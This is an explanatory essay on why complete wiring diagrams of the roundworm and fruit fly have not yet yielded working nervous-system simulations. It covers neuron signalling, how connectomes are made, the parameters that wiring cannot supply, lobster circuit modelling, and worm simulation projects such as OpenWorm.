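# Why complete wiring diagrams have not yet yielded working nervous-system simulations

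## What a wiring diagram records and what a working simulation would have to do

A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of contacts in each connection. Biologists made the first one for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, by Simon Fraser University's count. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, described how nearly all of them connect. Other groups have since mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, which has several hundred times as many neurons. No one has built a simulation from either map that reproduces the animal's normal range of behaviour.

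Computing power does not explain the delay. Around 2011, the online essay *Whole Brain Emulation* noted that computers had been able to handle 302 neurons for the 25 years the map had existed, yet the few attempts to simulate a complete worm had all filled gaps with guesswork or automated search. A single graphics processor can now run a simplified model of an entire insect nervous system, according to a survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In the discussion under the essay, David Dalrymple, who was then working on an emulation of the worm, offered an explanation by comparing a connectome to a circuit schematic with every component symbol erased and only the wires left. How far that comparison holds depends on how neurons signal and how much of the signalling an anatomist can see.

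### How neurons signal

A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other cells raise or lower it. Excitatory input makes the cell more active, while inhibitory input makes it less active. In most animals' brains, a neuron whose voltage passes a threshold fires a spike, an all-or-none electrical pulse that runs the length of the cell. The simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches the threshold. This model fits the worm poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a few of the worm's neurons appear to spike, and its motor neurons (the cells that drive muscle) probably pass on graded voltages, so a slightly stronger input gives a slightly stronger output.

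At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter, a small molecule that crosses a narrow gap and excites or inhibits the neuron on the other side. The signal travels in one direction. When the receiving cell is a muscle cell, the synapse is called a neuromuscular junction. A gap junction is a direct electrical contact between two neurons, and current can usually flow through it in both directions.

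Neurons can also influence one another without a synapse or gap junction between them, which is called extrasynaptic signalling. Many release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can diffuse to cells with no synapse from the sender. The effect is often neuromodulation, a chemical change in how neurons or synapses respond that leaves the wiring unchanged. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how certain modulators in crabs and lobsters can switch a neuron from the circuit that squeezes one part of the stomach to the one that works another part. White and colleagues, who mapped the worm, warned in their introduction that a reconstruction from micrographs was unlikely to match the functional connections exactly, partly because peptide transmitters can act at a distance.

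### How anatomists make a connectome

According to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, many nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, too thin for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Anatomists therefore use electron microscopes, which require dead tissue cut into very thin slices. White's group soaked worms for an hour in osmium tetroxide, a fixative that gave good contrast to the cell membranes. They set the worms in hard resin, cut them with a diamond knife into sections about 50 nanometres thick, stained the sections with uranium and lead salts, and photographed them.

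The group then traced each fibre through the stack of slices to recover the shape of its cell. A fibre cut crosswise appears as a small closed outline, which shifts slightly from one slice to the next. The group did most of the tracing by hand on about 8,000 prints, writing a number on each outline. When two numbered tracks met at a branch, they replaced one number with the other. They then listed every synapse along each fibre. Each synapse belongs to two cells and should therefore appear on two lists, so the group re-examined any that appeared on only one.

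*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) reports that the original worm map took 15 years, counting from when John White joined the project in 1969. White first tried to do the tracing by computer, but the laboratory's room-sized machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the task. Laboratories still fix, slice and image tissue and trace the neurons, but software now does most of the tracing. People then proofread the result for places where the program has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. Zanichelli and colleagues put the estimated cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish.

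The finished wiring diagram is a table. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, write it as a matrix $A$ in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synaptic contacts from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. For chemical synapses, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ can differ, because the micrographs show which side holds the packets of transmitter. Gap junctions go into a separate matrix, where the two entries for each pair are always equal. The largest count that White and colleagues found between two fibres was nineteen, from neuron AVDL onto neuron AVAR. Around five was more typical, and many pairs had just one.

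Each entry in the wiring diagram is only a count of contacts. Varshney and colleagues gave every contact the same weight regardless of its apparent size, and they could not tell from the micrographs whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Counting also takes judgement, because one release site often faces two neighbouring fibres and the image does not show which of them receives the signal.

### The 1986 map and its successors

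The 1986 map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 neuromuscular junctions and 600 gap junctions. It groups the 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections, so neurons that differ only in position share a class. It leaves out the wiring of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose 20 neurons form a nearly separate system that Albertson and Thomson described in 1976.

It is also a composite of several worms. White and colleagues had five overlapping series of sections from different animals, and joined them by matching cells where the series overlapped. An old hermaphrodite supplied the front half of the body, including the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres around the throat that is the closest thing the worm has to a brain. Another hermaphrodite supplied the tail. Neither covered the stretch in between, so the group used a male for it, after finding that his motor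 neurons there connected much as a hermaphrodite's do further forward. A larva in its last stage before adulthood provided a second complete nerve ring, which they used as a check but left out of the composite.

The tracing was very accurate. When biologists later made worm neurons glow with a fluorescent protein and compared their shapes with the map, they found a single error, Emmons reports. The list of contacts has needed far more revision. Varshney and colleagues found a major gap in the ventral cord, the main nerve along the belly, and filled it partly from new micrographs. They still called their own version incomplete. Earlier work had sampled several nerve cords too sparsely, and many gap junctions were probably missed because the usual ways of fixing and imaging tissue make them hard to identify. In 2019 Cook and colleagues remapped both sexes and also measured each synapse's size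 by the number of consecutive slices it spans. Their university, Albert Einstein College of Medicine (2019), announced the result as the first complete wiring diagram of any animal's nervous system, although the first is usually dated to 1986.

The revisions are large enough to matter to anyone building a model. *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* lists 2,194 connections among 279 neurons in the 2011 map and 3,565 among 280 in the 2019 map of the hermaphrodite. One extra neuron cannot account for a rise of more than 60%. The number of connections evidently still depends on which images the anatomists had and how they scored them, so two simulations of the worm connectome may start from noticeably different networks.

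Some of the variation comes from the worms themselves. Witvliet and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brain at several stages of development and found that some chemical synapses differ between genetically identical animals. White and colleagues (1986) had already seen small single synapses that were present in one worm and missing in the next, which they thought were probably unimportant. They also found that the fibre of a neuron called RID ran round the left side of the nerve ring in one animal and the right side in another, yet kept the same position relative to its neighbours. But in the old hermaphrodite, the motor neuron RMFR lacked the branch that carries all its contacts with muscle, which must have changed what the cell could do.

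Zanichelli and colleagues think worm wiring is uniform enough that mapping more individuals may add little compared with mapping other species. That seems right for modeling a typical worm, but it is less reassuring for checking a model against recorded activity, because very few data sets include both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. The model's connections therefore usually come from one animal and the activity it is meant to reproduce from another, so part of any mismatch may reflect differences between the animals rather than an error.

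### What the worm map has explained

Researchers soon used the map, together with experiments, to explain some behaviour. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston identified likely touch receptors by their position and unusual internal structure, killed them with a laser, and showed that the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. Touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forwards, and those in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backwards, so the worm moves away from whatever touched it.

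The same approach did not work for the nerve ring, which controls most of what a worm does. Emmons writes that its neurons are so heavily cross-connected that one can get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps, and that no clear circuits stand out from the diagram. Nine years later, he opened his reanalysis of the newer maps, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* (Emmons, 2024), by acknowledging that the circuits behind behaviour were still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons unknown.

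Neuroscientists have disagreed about how much the worm connectome explains. At a public debate reported by Scientific American, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that the connectome by itself had not explained anything. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that her laboratory consulted the diagram in every experiment and drew hypotheses from it. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because Bargmann was describing a diagram used by people who could also run experiments, while Movshon was describing the diagram alone. A simulation built only from wiring has no such experiments to draw on. Oliver Hobert of Columbia University compared the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving.

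### The fly maps

The maps of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* are much larger. FlyWire, a project that combined automated tracing with proofreading by a large community, published a map of an adult female's whole brain in 2024, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2025) followed with the entire central nervous system of an adult male, about 166,000 neurons. The male map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. A simulation of the female brain alone would leave out those neurons. Each map comes from a single fly, unlike the composite worm map.

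### What would count as success

A model can resemble an animal only superficially, so a working simulation has to be defined. Zanichelli and colleagues take their terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the real system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever its internal workings. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions well but, if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, will most likely make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

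Because that definition applies "at a chosen level of detail," a model with a single voltage per neuron can be an emulation at that level even though it ignores every molecule inside the cell. Experiments must determine whether the level is fine enough. An emulation can still be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate quantity to measure. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

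Most attempts on the worm and the fly are connectome-constrained models. The measured wiring fixes which cells connect, and the builder assumes or fits everything else. Each unmeasured number the builder supplies is a free parameter. With enough free parameters, many different internal arrangements will produce the same output, and most of them will be wrong. A fair test therefore has to check more than the output used for fitting. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed tests of this kind, and they ask for checks against controlled interventions. The scales on which they rate models suggest other tests, running from simple responses to complex behaviour, from familiar conditions to new ones, and from learning over seconds to learning over years. The following four tests cover these points, roughly in order of difficulty.

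The easiest test is to reproduce one behaviour, such as crawling. This often requires an embodied model, in which a simulated or robotic body supplies the brain model's input and acts on its output. A model that passes counts as a simulation of that behaviour, but passing is weak evidence about how the real nervous system produces it. A builder can adjust free parameters until the body moves correctly, and the mechanics of a well-designed body may produce much of the movement.

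It is harder to predict the effect of a perturbation, in which an experimenter activates or silences a chosen neuron and sees what changes elsewhere. Chalfie and Sulston did this by killing cells with a laser. Most laboratories now prefer optogenetics, which genetically modifies chosen neurons so that light can switch them on or off, leaving the animal intact. If a model correctly predicts the effect of silencing a neuron in an experiment that was not used to fit it, the model has probably captured some of the real causes, and this is the least that would count as evidence for emulation.

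A third test is to predict activity over time in conditions that played no part in building the model. The data mostly come from calcium imaging, which records neural activity using a protein that glows brighter as calcium rises in an active cell. Atanas and colleagues (2023), for example, recorded about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 freely moving worms, at 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes per animal. A builder might fit a model to worms on food and then use it to predict activity after the food disappears, when a real worm first searches nearby with sharp turns and later ranges further. The prediction has to stay close to the recorded activity for minutes, through changes of behaviour, because calcium signals change so little in half a second that predicting the next image is easy.

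The most demanding test of a simulation is whether it learns as the animal does. Worms become more attracted to odours they have encountered alongside food, and avoid chemicals and temperatures they have encountered alongside harm. To match this, a model has to change its connections or cell properties with experience, by the same rules and at the same pace as the worm. A connectome is mapped after death and records the wiring at a single moment, so it does not include these rules.

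## The values a simulation needs that the wiring does not give

A simulation of a nervous system advances in small time steps. At each step, it calculates how every neuron's voltage will change, using an equation for the currents into and out of the cell. A wiring diagram gives some of the numbers in that equation, and the modeller has to measure, borrow or guess the rest.

### An equation for one neuron

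Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley introduced equations of this kind in 1952. A fairly general version, for a neuron $j$ that receives signals from other neurons $i$, is

$$C_j \frac{dV_j}{dt} = -g^{L}_{j}(V_j - E^{L}_{j}) - \sum_k g_{jk}\,a_{jk}(V_j - E_k) - \sum_i A_{ij}\,q_{ij}\,s_{ij}(V_j - E_{ij}) + \sum_i G_{ij}\,r_{ij}(V_i - V_j) + I_j(t)$$

On the left, $V_j$ is the cell's voltage and $C_j$ is its capacitance, the amount of charge it takes to change that voltage by one unit. The terms on the right are, in order, the leak current, the currents through the cell's ion channels, the input from chemical synapses, the input from gap junctions, and any outside input, such as a signal from a sense organ. The first three have the same form: a conductance, which measures how easily current flows, multiplied by the difference between $V_j$ and a reversal voltage $E$. Each of these currents drives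 $V_j$ towards that current's reversal voltage and falls to zero when $V_j$ reaches it.

The wiring diagram supplies the contact counts $A_{ij}$ and the gap-junction counts $G_{ij}$. In the 2019 worm map, only 3,565 of the 78,120 possible connections between neurons exist, so a modeller can set about 95% of the synaptic strengths to zero. The electron micrographs also show each cell's shape, which a table of contact counts leaves out. The shape gives a fair estimate of the cell's capacitance, which is roughly proportional to its membrane area, and some indication of how long a signal takes to travel along a fibre.

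The strength of one contact, $q_{ij}$, is harder to determine. Modellers usually assume that a connection with more contacts is stronger, but ranking connections by count would have picked the wrong ones in the worm's touch response. The touch cells in the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one class, PVC, is essential for the worm to move away from a touch on the tail, and PLM reaches it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions. For a touch on the head, the link that matters consists of two gap junctions out of 58 synapses.

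A synapse excites the receiving cell if its reversal voltage $E_{ij}$ is high and inhibits it if the voltage is low. The receptors on the receiving cell set this voltage, and electron micrographs do not show them. Fly modellers therefore predict which transmitter each neuron releases and infer from that whether its synapses excite or inhibit. *Connectomes*, a review of the uses of wiring maps, points out that errors in these predictions carry through into the simulated activity. Even a correct prediction can mislead, because glutamate, for example, excites most of its targets in the mammalian cortex but inhibits its targets in the circuit that moves a lobster's stomach.

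Timing enters through $s_{ij}$, a number between 0 and 1 for how far the synapse is switched on. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who modelled the lobster circuit, used a standard description:

$$\tau_s \frac{ds_{ij}}{dt} = \bar{s}(V_i) - s_{ij}, \qquad \bar{s}(V_i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left((V_{th} - V_i)/\Delta\right)}$$

Here $V_{th}$ is the sender's voltage at which the synapse is half on, $\Delta$ sets how sharply the synapse responds, and $\tau_s$ sets how quickly. With their choice of $V_{th}$ = −35 millivolts and $\Delta$ = 5 millivolts, a sender at −45 millivolts switches the synapse 12% on and a sender at −35 switches it 50% on, so an error of 10 millivolts in the threshold changes the input about fourfold. Speed also matters, because in some of their networks, strengthening slow synapses at the expense of fast ones reversed the order in which two cells fired. Real synapses add a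 delay between the sender's signal and the receiver's response, which would be one more number per connection. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists this delay among the things the fly connectome lacks, along with the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Those electrical properties are in the first two terms on the right of the neuron equation, and the wiring diagram does not give the values for either. The capacitance divided by the leak conductance, $C_j/g^L_j$, is the cell's time constant, which is roughly how long the effect of an input lasts. Ion channels are proteins in the membrane that let particular charged atoms through. Many open and close with voltage, so the open fraction $a_{jk}$ needs its own equations. The mix of channels determines whether a neuron spikes, at what threshold, and whether it fires steadily or in bursts. A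 leaky integrate-and-fire model replaces the channel equations with a fixed threshold and a reset. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings exist for only a small subset of the worm's channels, and that modellers have filled in the others from related channels in other species.

A simulation also needs a starting value for every voltage, channel and synapse, because the equation gives only their rates of change. Fixed tissue preserves none of these values. The choice of starting values often matters little. Prinz and colleagues ran each of their models for three simulated seconds before analysing its activity, so that the effects of the starting values could die away. In a circuit with more than one stable pattern of activity, though, those effects may be permanent.

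Finally, the equation treats $q_{ij}$ as a constant, but in a living animal it changes. Some synapses strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second of use, and others change over hours. Over longer periods, neurons grow new contacts and lose old ones, which alters $A_{ij}$. A model that learns therefore needs a rule for these changes. One of the simplest strengthens a connection by $\eta x_i x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two cells and $\eta$ is the rate of learning. Even this rule needs a value of $\eta$ for each kind of synapse and some way to stop the strengths from growing forever. The actual rules differ between synapses and may depend on chemical signals from other cells. A modeller can't work them out from the finished wiring, because many different rules and histories could have produced it.

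### How many unknowns the worm has

The number of missing values depends on how detailed the model is. The table gives rough totals for the 280 neurons and 3,565 connections of the 2019 map, plus one unknown for each of the roughly 600 gap junctions counted in 1986.

| Level of detail | Unknowns per neuron | Unknowns per chemical connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voltage per neuron | 3 (resting level, time constant, threshold) | 1 (strength, with its sign) | about 5,000 |
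| Ion channels, with their behaviour taken from the literature | 47 | 5 | about 32,000 |
| Ion channels, with every number left open | 203 | 5 | about 75,000 |

The figures of 47 and 203 come from a model of a single worm neuron with 16 kinds of ion current. *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* calls this model the most detailed available for the animal. The 47 are 16 conductances, 4 reversal voltages, the capacitance and 26 starting values. The five unknowns per connection are the strength, reversal voltage, threshold, steepness and speed in the synapse equations above.

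These totals could shrink a good deal if cells share values. A given channel protein probably behaves much the same way in every cell, so most of the values that make up the difference between 47 and 203 might need measuring only once for the whole animal. Neurons of the same class may also share values. The 2024 simulation of the fly brain is an extreme case of sharing. As Mineault explains, it treated all neurons as identical and scaled every connection by a single fitted constant. The totals could also grow, because they leave out neuropeptides and the rules of learning. They also treat each neuron as one compartment with one voltage, although some worm neurons process separate signals in different parts of the cell.

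An alternative to counting ion channels is to describe each neuron by its input-output function, the rule that turns the activity of the cells that influence it into its own activity. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) propose this in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*. Two neurons with different channels but the same rule would then count as the same. This could save a great deal of measurement if the rule holds in all the conditions the animal meets, but the wiring diagram does not contain the rule either.

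### Two cells, one unmeasured number

A circuit of two cells is enough to show what a single missing value can do. Each cell receives a steady drive of 10 and inhibits the other with strength $w$, so their activities settle where

$$x_1 = \max(0,\ 10 - w x_2), \qquad x_2 = \max(0,\ 10 - w x_1)$$

The equation includes a maximum because activity cannot fall below zero. If $w = 0.5$, both cells settle at $10/1.5$, or about 6.7. If $w = 2$, one settles at 10 and the other at 0. The active cell sends inhibition of 20, which more than cancels the other's drive, and the silent cell sends nothing back. The pair acts as a switch. The cell that starts out more active silences the other, but a strong enough extra input to the silent cell reverses their roles, and they stay reversed after that input ends.

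Equal activities of 3.3 would also satisfy the equations at $w = 2$, but the slightest imbalance destroys that state. To see why, suppose each activity moves towards its target with a time constant $\tau$, so that $\tau\,dx_1/dt = -x_1 + \max(0, 10 - w x_2)$, and likewise for $x_2$. While both cells are active, subtracting one equation from the other gives the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$:

$$\tau \frac{dd}{dt} = (w - 1)\,d$$

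The difference shrinks when $w$ is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. An estimate that put $w$ between 0.7 and 1.4 would be fairly precise for a synaptic measurement, but it would not tell a modeller whether this pair balances its inputs or selects one. In both cases, the wiring diagram shows one inhibitory connection in each direction.

Experimenters took two crab neurons that had no synapses between them and used a computer to inject the currents that mutual inhibition would have produced. The cells began to fire in alternation. Changing the strength of the artificial synapses greatly altered the period of the rhythm, and so did changing the amount of one ion current while leaving the synapses alone. Haspel and colleagues quote Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder's 2013 conclusion that nobody could predict the dynamics of even two neurons from their wiring without also knowing the strengths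 and timing of the synapses and the properties of the cells.

### The crab's stomach circuit

The crab neurons came from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 cells that drives the muscles of the stomach. Researchers mapped it decades ago by recording from its neurons with electrodes, so they knew from the start which connections carry signals and that the chemical synapses among these cells are inhibitory. It is better characterised than any circuit mapped by electron microscopy alone. It generates a continuous pyloric rhythm, in which different cells burst in turn over three phases, and an intermittent gastric mill rhythm.

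Even this map does not determine what the circuit does, because its behaviour depends on which neuromodulators are present. Neuromodulators can alter every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. A synapse visible in the anatomy may have no effect under some conditions and a strong effect under others. Modulators can also make a steadily firing cell fire in bursts, change the speed of a rhythm, or start and stop an entire circuit. In the neuron equation, the channel conductances $g_{jk}$ and synaptic strengths $q_{ij}$ change over seconds to hours while $A_{ij}$ and $G_{ij}$ stay the same. Measuring every value correctly on one occasion would therefore give a model of the ganglion in only one chemical state.

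Prinz and colleagues asked how precisely the values must be set for the pyloric rhythm to appear. They reduced the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each cell and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, which took several months on a computer cluster.

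About 4 million networks, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, requiring 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 networks, 2.2% of the total. All 150 possible combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from the cell called LP to the one called PY, had to be weak, as it is in the animal. In one pair of networks with almost indistinguishable activity, every conductance the researchers compared differed at least threefold. Conversely, networks with identical synapses but different cells produced completely different rhythms.

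Showing that such variety is possible in a model does not show that animals use it. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulations was adequate for deciding how real circuits are built. Two of them, Attila Szucs and Allen Selverston, have argued that the circuit's consistent activity suggests its parameters are tightly regulated. But measurements of individual ion currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer networks might qualify if each had to respond properly to neuromodulators. When modellers later imposed such a requirement, using simulated dopamine and a drug that blocks potassium channels, the networks that met it still differed widely in some of their values.

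### Why a matching output is weak evidence

If half a million parameter sets out of 20 million can produce a lobster's rhythm, the builder of a simulation does not have to find the exact values of one particular lobster. OpenWorm, the volunteer project to simulate the worm, likewise describes its goal in its *Frequently Asked Questions* as finding the whole space of parameter sets that work. But the values in each set have to suit one another. A strong current in one place may compensate for a weak synapse somewhere else, so the average of several working sets may not work. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues reported a failure of this kind in a model neuron in 2002. This is a problem for worm modellers, who have little choice but to combine measurements from many animals.

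A close match to recordings is weak evidence that a model's parameter values are right. The single-neuron study that supplied the counts of 47 and 203 introduced EP-GAN, a machine-learning method that estimates a neuron's parameters from electrode recordings, and applied it to nine worm neurons. The typical error in the predicted voltage was 2.5 millivolts with 47 adjustable parameters and 2.7 with 175. Repeated recordings of real neurons differed by more than that, 4.8 millivolts on average, so the voltages gave no reason to prefer either version. The same parameters did worse at predicting the steady current that flows when an experimenter holds the cell at a fixed voltage. EP-GAN's errors there were generally larger than those of older methods that had fitted the voltages less well. Its developers state that it does not necessarily recover the true parameters, because several sets can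 account for the same recordings.

*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) notes that neurons with very different parameters can behave alike in isolation but respond very differently to the same disturbance. A model fitted to an undisturbed animal could therefore closely reproduce its activity with the wrong parameter values, then fail when someone silences a neuron or adds a neuromodulator.

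Errors in some values probably matter more than errors in others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the pyloric circuit, varied the parameters of 100 models that had different starting values but similar rhythms. The rhythms tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. If other circuits are similar, the largest errors will come from the cells' own channels, about which a connectome gives no information. A rhythm generator may be a special case, though, because its cells tend to burst on their own and its synapses mostly set the order of the bursts. The behavior of the two-cell switch, by contrast, depended entirely on the synapse.

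### What follows for larger brains

Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, used the stomatogastric ganglion and the worm to argue against the large simulations of mammalian brains then under way. Biologists had studied these small systems thoroughly and still did not completely understand them, mainly because their parameters vary between animals and change over time. A mammalian brain has the same problem, with far more neurons and much less data on each. Stiefel and Brooks had three other objections: the projects usually lacked a clear hypothesis to test, brains are organised at several levels that call for different methods, and each animal's brain suits its particular environment. They wrote that none of the simulations had come close to explaining even animal behaviour.

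Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argued the opposite in the same year, though not as a reply, saying that simulations of large networks would probably be indispensable to brain research. The two positions are partly compatible. A large simulation can be a good way to work out what a hypothesis implies, even if nobody believes all of its parameter values. Calling it an emulation of a particular brain is a much stronger claim, to which the objection about parameters fully applies.

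With just three unknowns per neuron, a model built from the FlyWire map of 139,000 fly neurons would need more than 400,000 values, not counting the strengths of its synapses. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) argues that a connectome is unlikely to be enough to build a model of the vertebrate retina from the bottom up, because too many synaptic weights and ion channels would remain unknown. It suggests choosing the missing values so that the model performs a useful task well. A model of part of the fly's visual system does this with only 734 free parameters, according to *FlyHack* (2026), because all neurons of the same type share their values.

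Haspel and colleagues are more pessimistic. Based on the lobster simulations, they think it is essentially impossible to infer the interactions between neurons from behaviour, or even from recordings of ongoing activity. They want experiments that stimulate some neurons and measure the effect on others. They think such data were the main thing the effort to simulate the worm lacked, and that it had lacked them from the beginning.

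## Attempts to simulate the worm, from 1991 to OpenWorm and after

Worm modellers have filled in the values missing from the wiring diagram in different ways. Early modellers guessed them or had a computer search for values that made a virtual body move correctly. OpenWorm took many from measurements of other kinds of cell. The newest models use values estimated from recordings of living worms, which became plentiful enough for this only in the 2020s.

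### Early models and abandoned plans

In 1991, Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdős (a physicist, not the mathematician) modelled the forces between a crawling worm's body and its surroundings. They took the movement itself from published descriptions of behaviour. Their model covered locomotion and left out most of what the nervous system does. *The Si elegans project* (Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau, 2016) credits it with inspiring most later models of how the worm moves.

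Those later models differ in what produces the crawling wave. In 2010 Mailler and colleagues drove a rigid-bodied virtual worm with a central pattern generator, a circuit that makes a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. In 2012 Boyle and colleagues instead used feedback from the body, which kept the wave going by flipping model neurons between two states as the body bent. Both virtual worms moved forward, so forward movement alone cannot show which mechanism a real worm uses.

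Two groups planned much larger simulations in the late 1990s. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. According to OpenWorm's history of the field, the group published four papers on pieces of the model in 1997 and 1998 but never finished the whole. Its most useful result was a simple rule by which the worm computes how fast the concentration of a chemical is changing, which the researchers worked out from physiological recordings, laser ablation and modelling. They then used the rule to steer a small robot by light. The Perfect C. elegans Project, a collaboration between Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland, aimed to build a complete synthetic worm, down to the interactions of its genes. It produced an initial report in 1998 and a program for displaying the developing embryo, but Petrushin and colleagues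 found no follow-up.

The Virtual C. elegans project, at Hiroshima and Osaka universities, got further in 2004 and 2005. The researchers simulated the motor-control circuits and wanted the worm to back away from a poke on the head. They knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of values, keeps the best and varies them over repeated rounds. The virtual worm backed away, but the algorithm had selected the connection strengths for producing that response. A companion model used a neural oscillator to produce rhythmic movements that resembled those of normal and mutant worms. Michael Skuhersky, who is working on another worm simulation, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2025 that the Hiroshima worm could do little beyond responding to a poke.

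### Nemaload

David Dalrymple's project at MIT, Nemaload (short for "nematode upload"), was designed to collect the missing data before anyone built a model. Petrushin and colleagues describe four stages. The first was to breed worms whose neurons both lit up when active and responded to light. The second was to record the activity of every neuron in freely moving animals. The third was to stimulate neurons one at a time with a custom-built holographic microscope to find out what each contributed to behaviour. In the fourth, Dalrymple would build a model, place it in a simulated environment and compare it with real worms.

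He expected to finish within two or three years, but he left in 2012, and the project never reached the modelling stage. OpenWorm gives its dates as 2011 to 2013, while Petrushin's group gives 2012 to 2014 and adds that the remaining work then merged with OpenWorm. Other laboratories later carried out something close to the plan's third stage for the neurons of the worm's head, and published the results in 2023.

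### How OpenWorm's model works

OpenWorm began with a tweet on New Year's Day 2010, in which Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, announced a resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. A year later he started the project with Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, and others. Within weeks they had recruited Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin, who were already building a virtual worm called CyberElegans in Russia. The volunteers made five releases by January 2014 and raised $121,000 on Kickstarter that May.

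The nervous system comes from c302, a program that generates a network model from a connectome. Users can choose how much detail each neuron has. The simplest version uses integrate-and-fire neurons, which the project considers wrong for the worm but keeps for testing the wiring. The most detailed version divides each neuron into several compartments. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for c302, recommends a version in between, in which each neuron is a sphere 5 micrometres across with a single voltage. Apart from the currents through synapses and gap junctions, four currents cross its membrane: a leak, two potassium currents and a calcium current.

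The model's chemical synapses follow equations of much the same form as those in the lobster models of Prinz and colleagues. They all have the same maximum conductance, 0.09 nanosiemens, and every gap junction has a conductance of 0.01 nanosiemens. The synaptic threshold is 0 millivolts, compared with −35 in the lobster models. Each neuron starts at −45 millivolts, where a synapse switches on at only about 0.01% of its maximum rate, so it has almost no effect until the sending neuron's voltage rises by tens of millivolts. Nobody has measured these values for most worm synapses, so the uniform ones in the model are placeholders.

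The four membrane currents in OpenWorm's standard c302 neuron are also placeholders. They come from Boyle and Cohen's 2008 model of the worm's muscle cells, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe OpenWorm as one of the projects that borrow channel properties from other species. All 302 neurons share these muscle-derived channels, so a touch receptor and a motor neuron differ only in their connections. The design document lists the shared channels as a known approximation, along with the uniform synapses and the single compartment.

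A separate program, Sibernetic, simulates the body. It represents the worm and the liquid around it as about 100,000 particles and calculates how each one moves under pressure and other forces from its neighbours. Some particles behave as liquid, some are elastic and form the body, and others mark solid boundaries. The technique, called smoothed particle hydrodynamics, suits a soft animal in a fluid because it needs no fixed grid.

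At each step of a combined run, c302 calculates the voltages of the motor neurons and the currents they send into 95 muscle cells. Each muscle's voltage determines how much calcium enters it, which determines how hard the muscle pulls. Sibernetic applies those pulls to the elastic particles, and the body bends, pushes against the liquid and moves. The virtual body could do this before it had any neurons. Fingas, in *Digitally simulated worm wriggles for the first time (video)*, reported that an algorithm had triggered the muscle contractions directly, that the nervous system was still to come, and that a run took 72 hours.

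Information flows only from the neurons to the body. The simulated worm has no sense of touch, taste or temperature, and its neurons receive no signal when its body bends. OpenWorm (2021) listed sensory feedback as ongoing and future work on a conference poster, and five years later it was still only planned.

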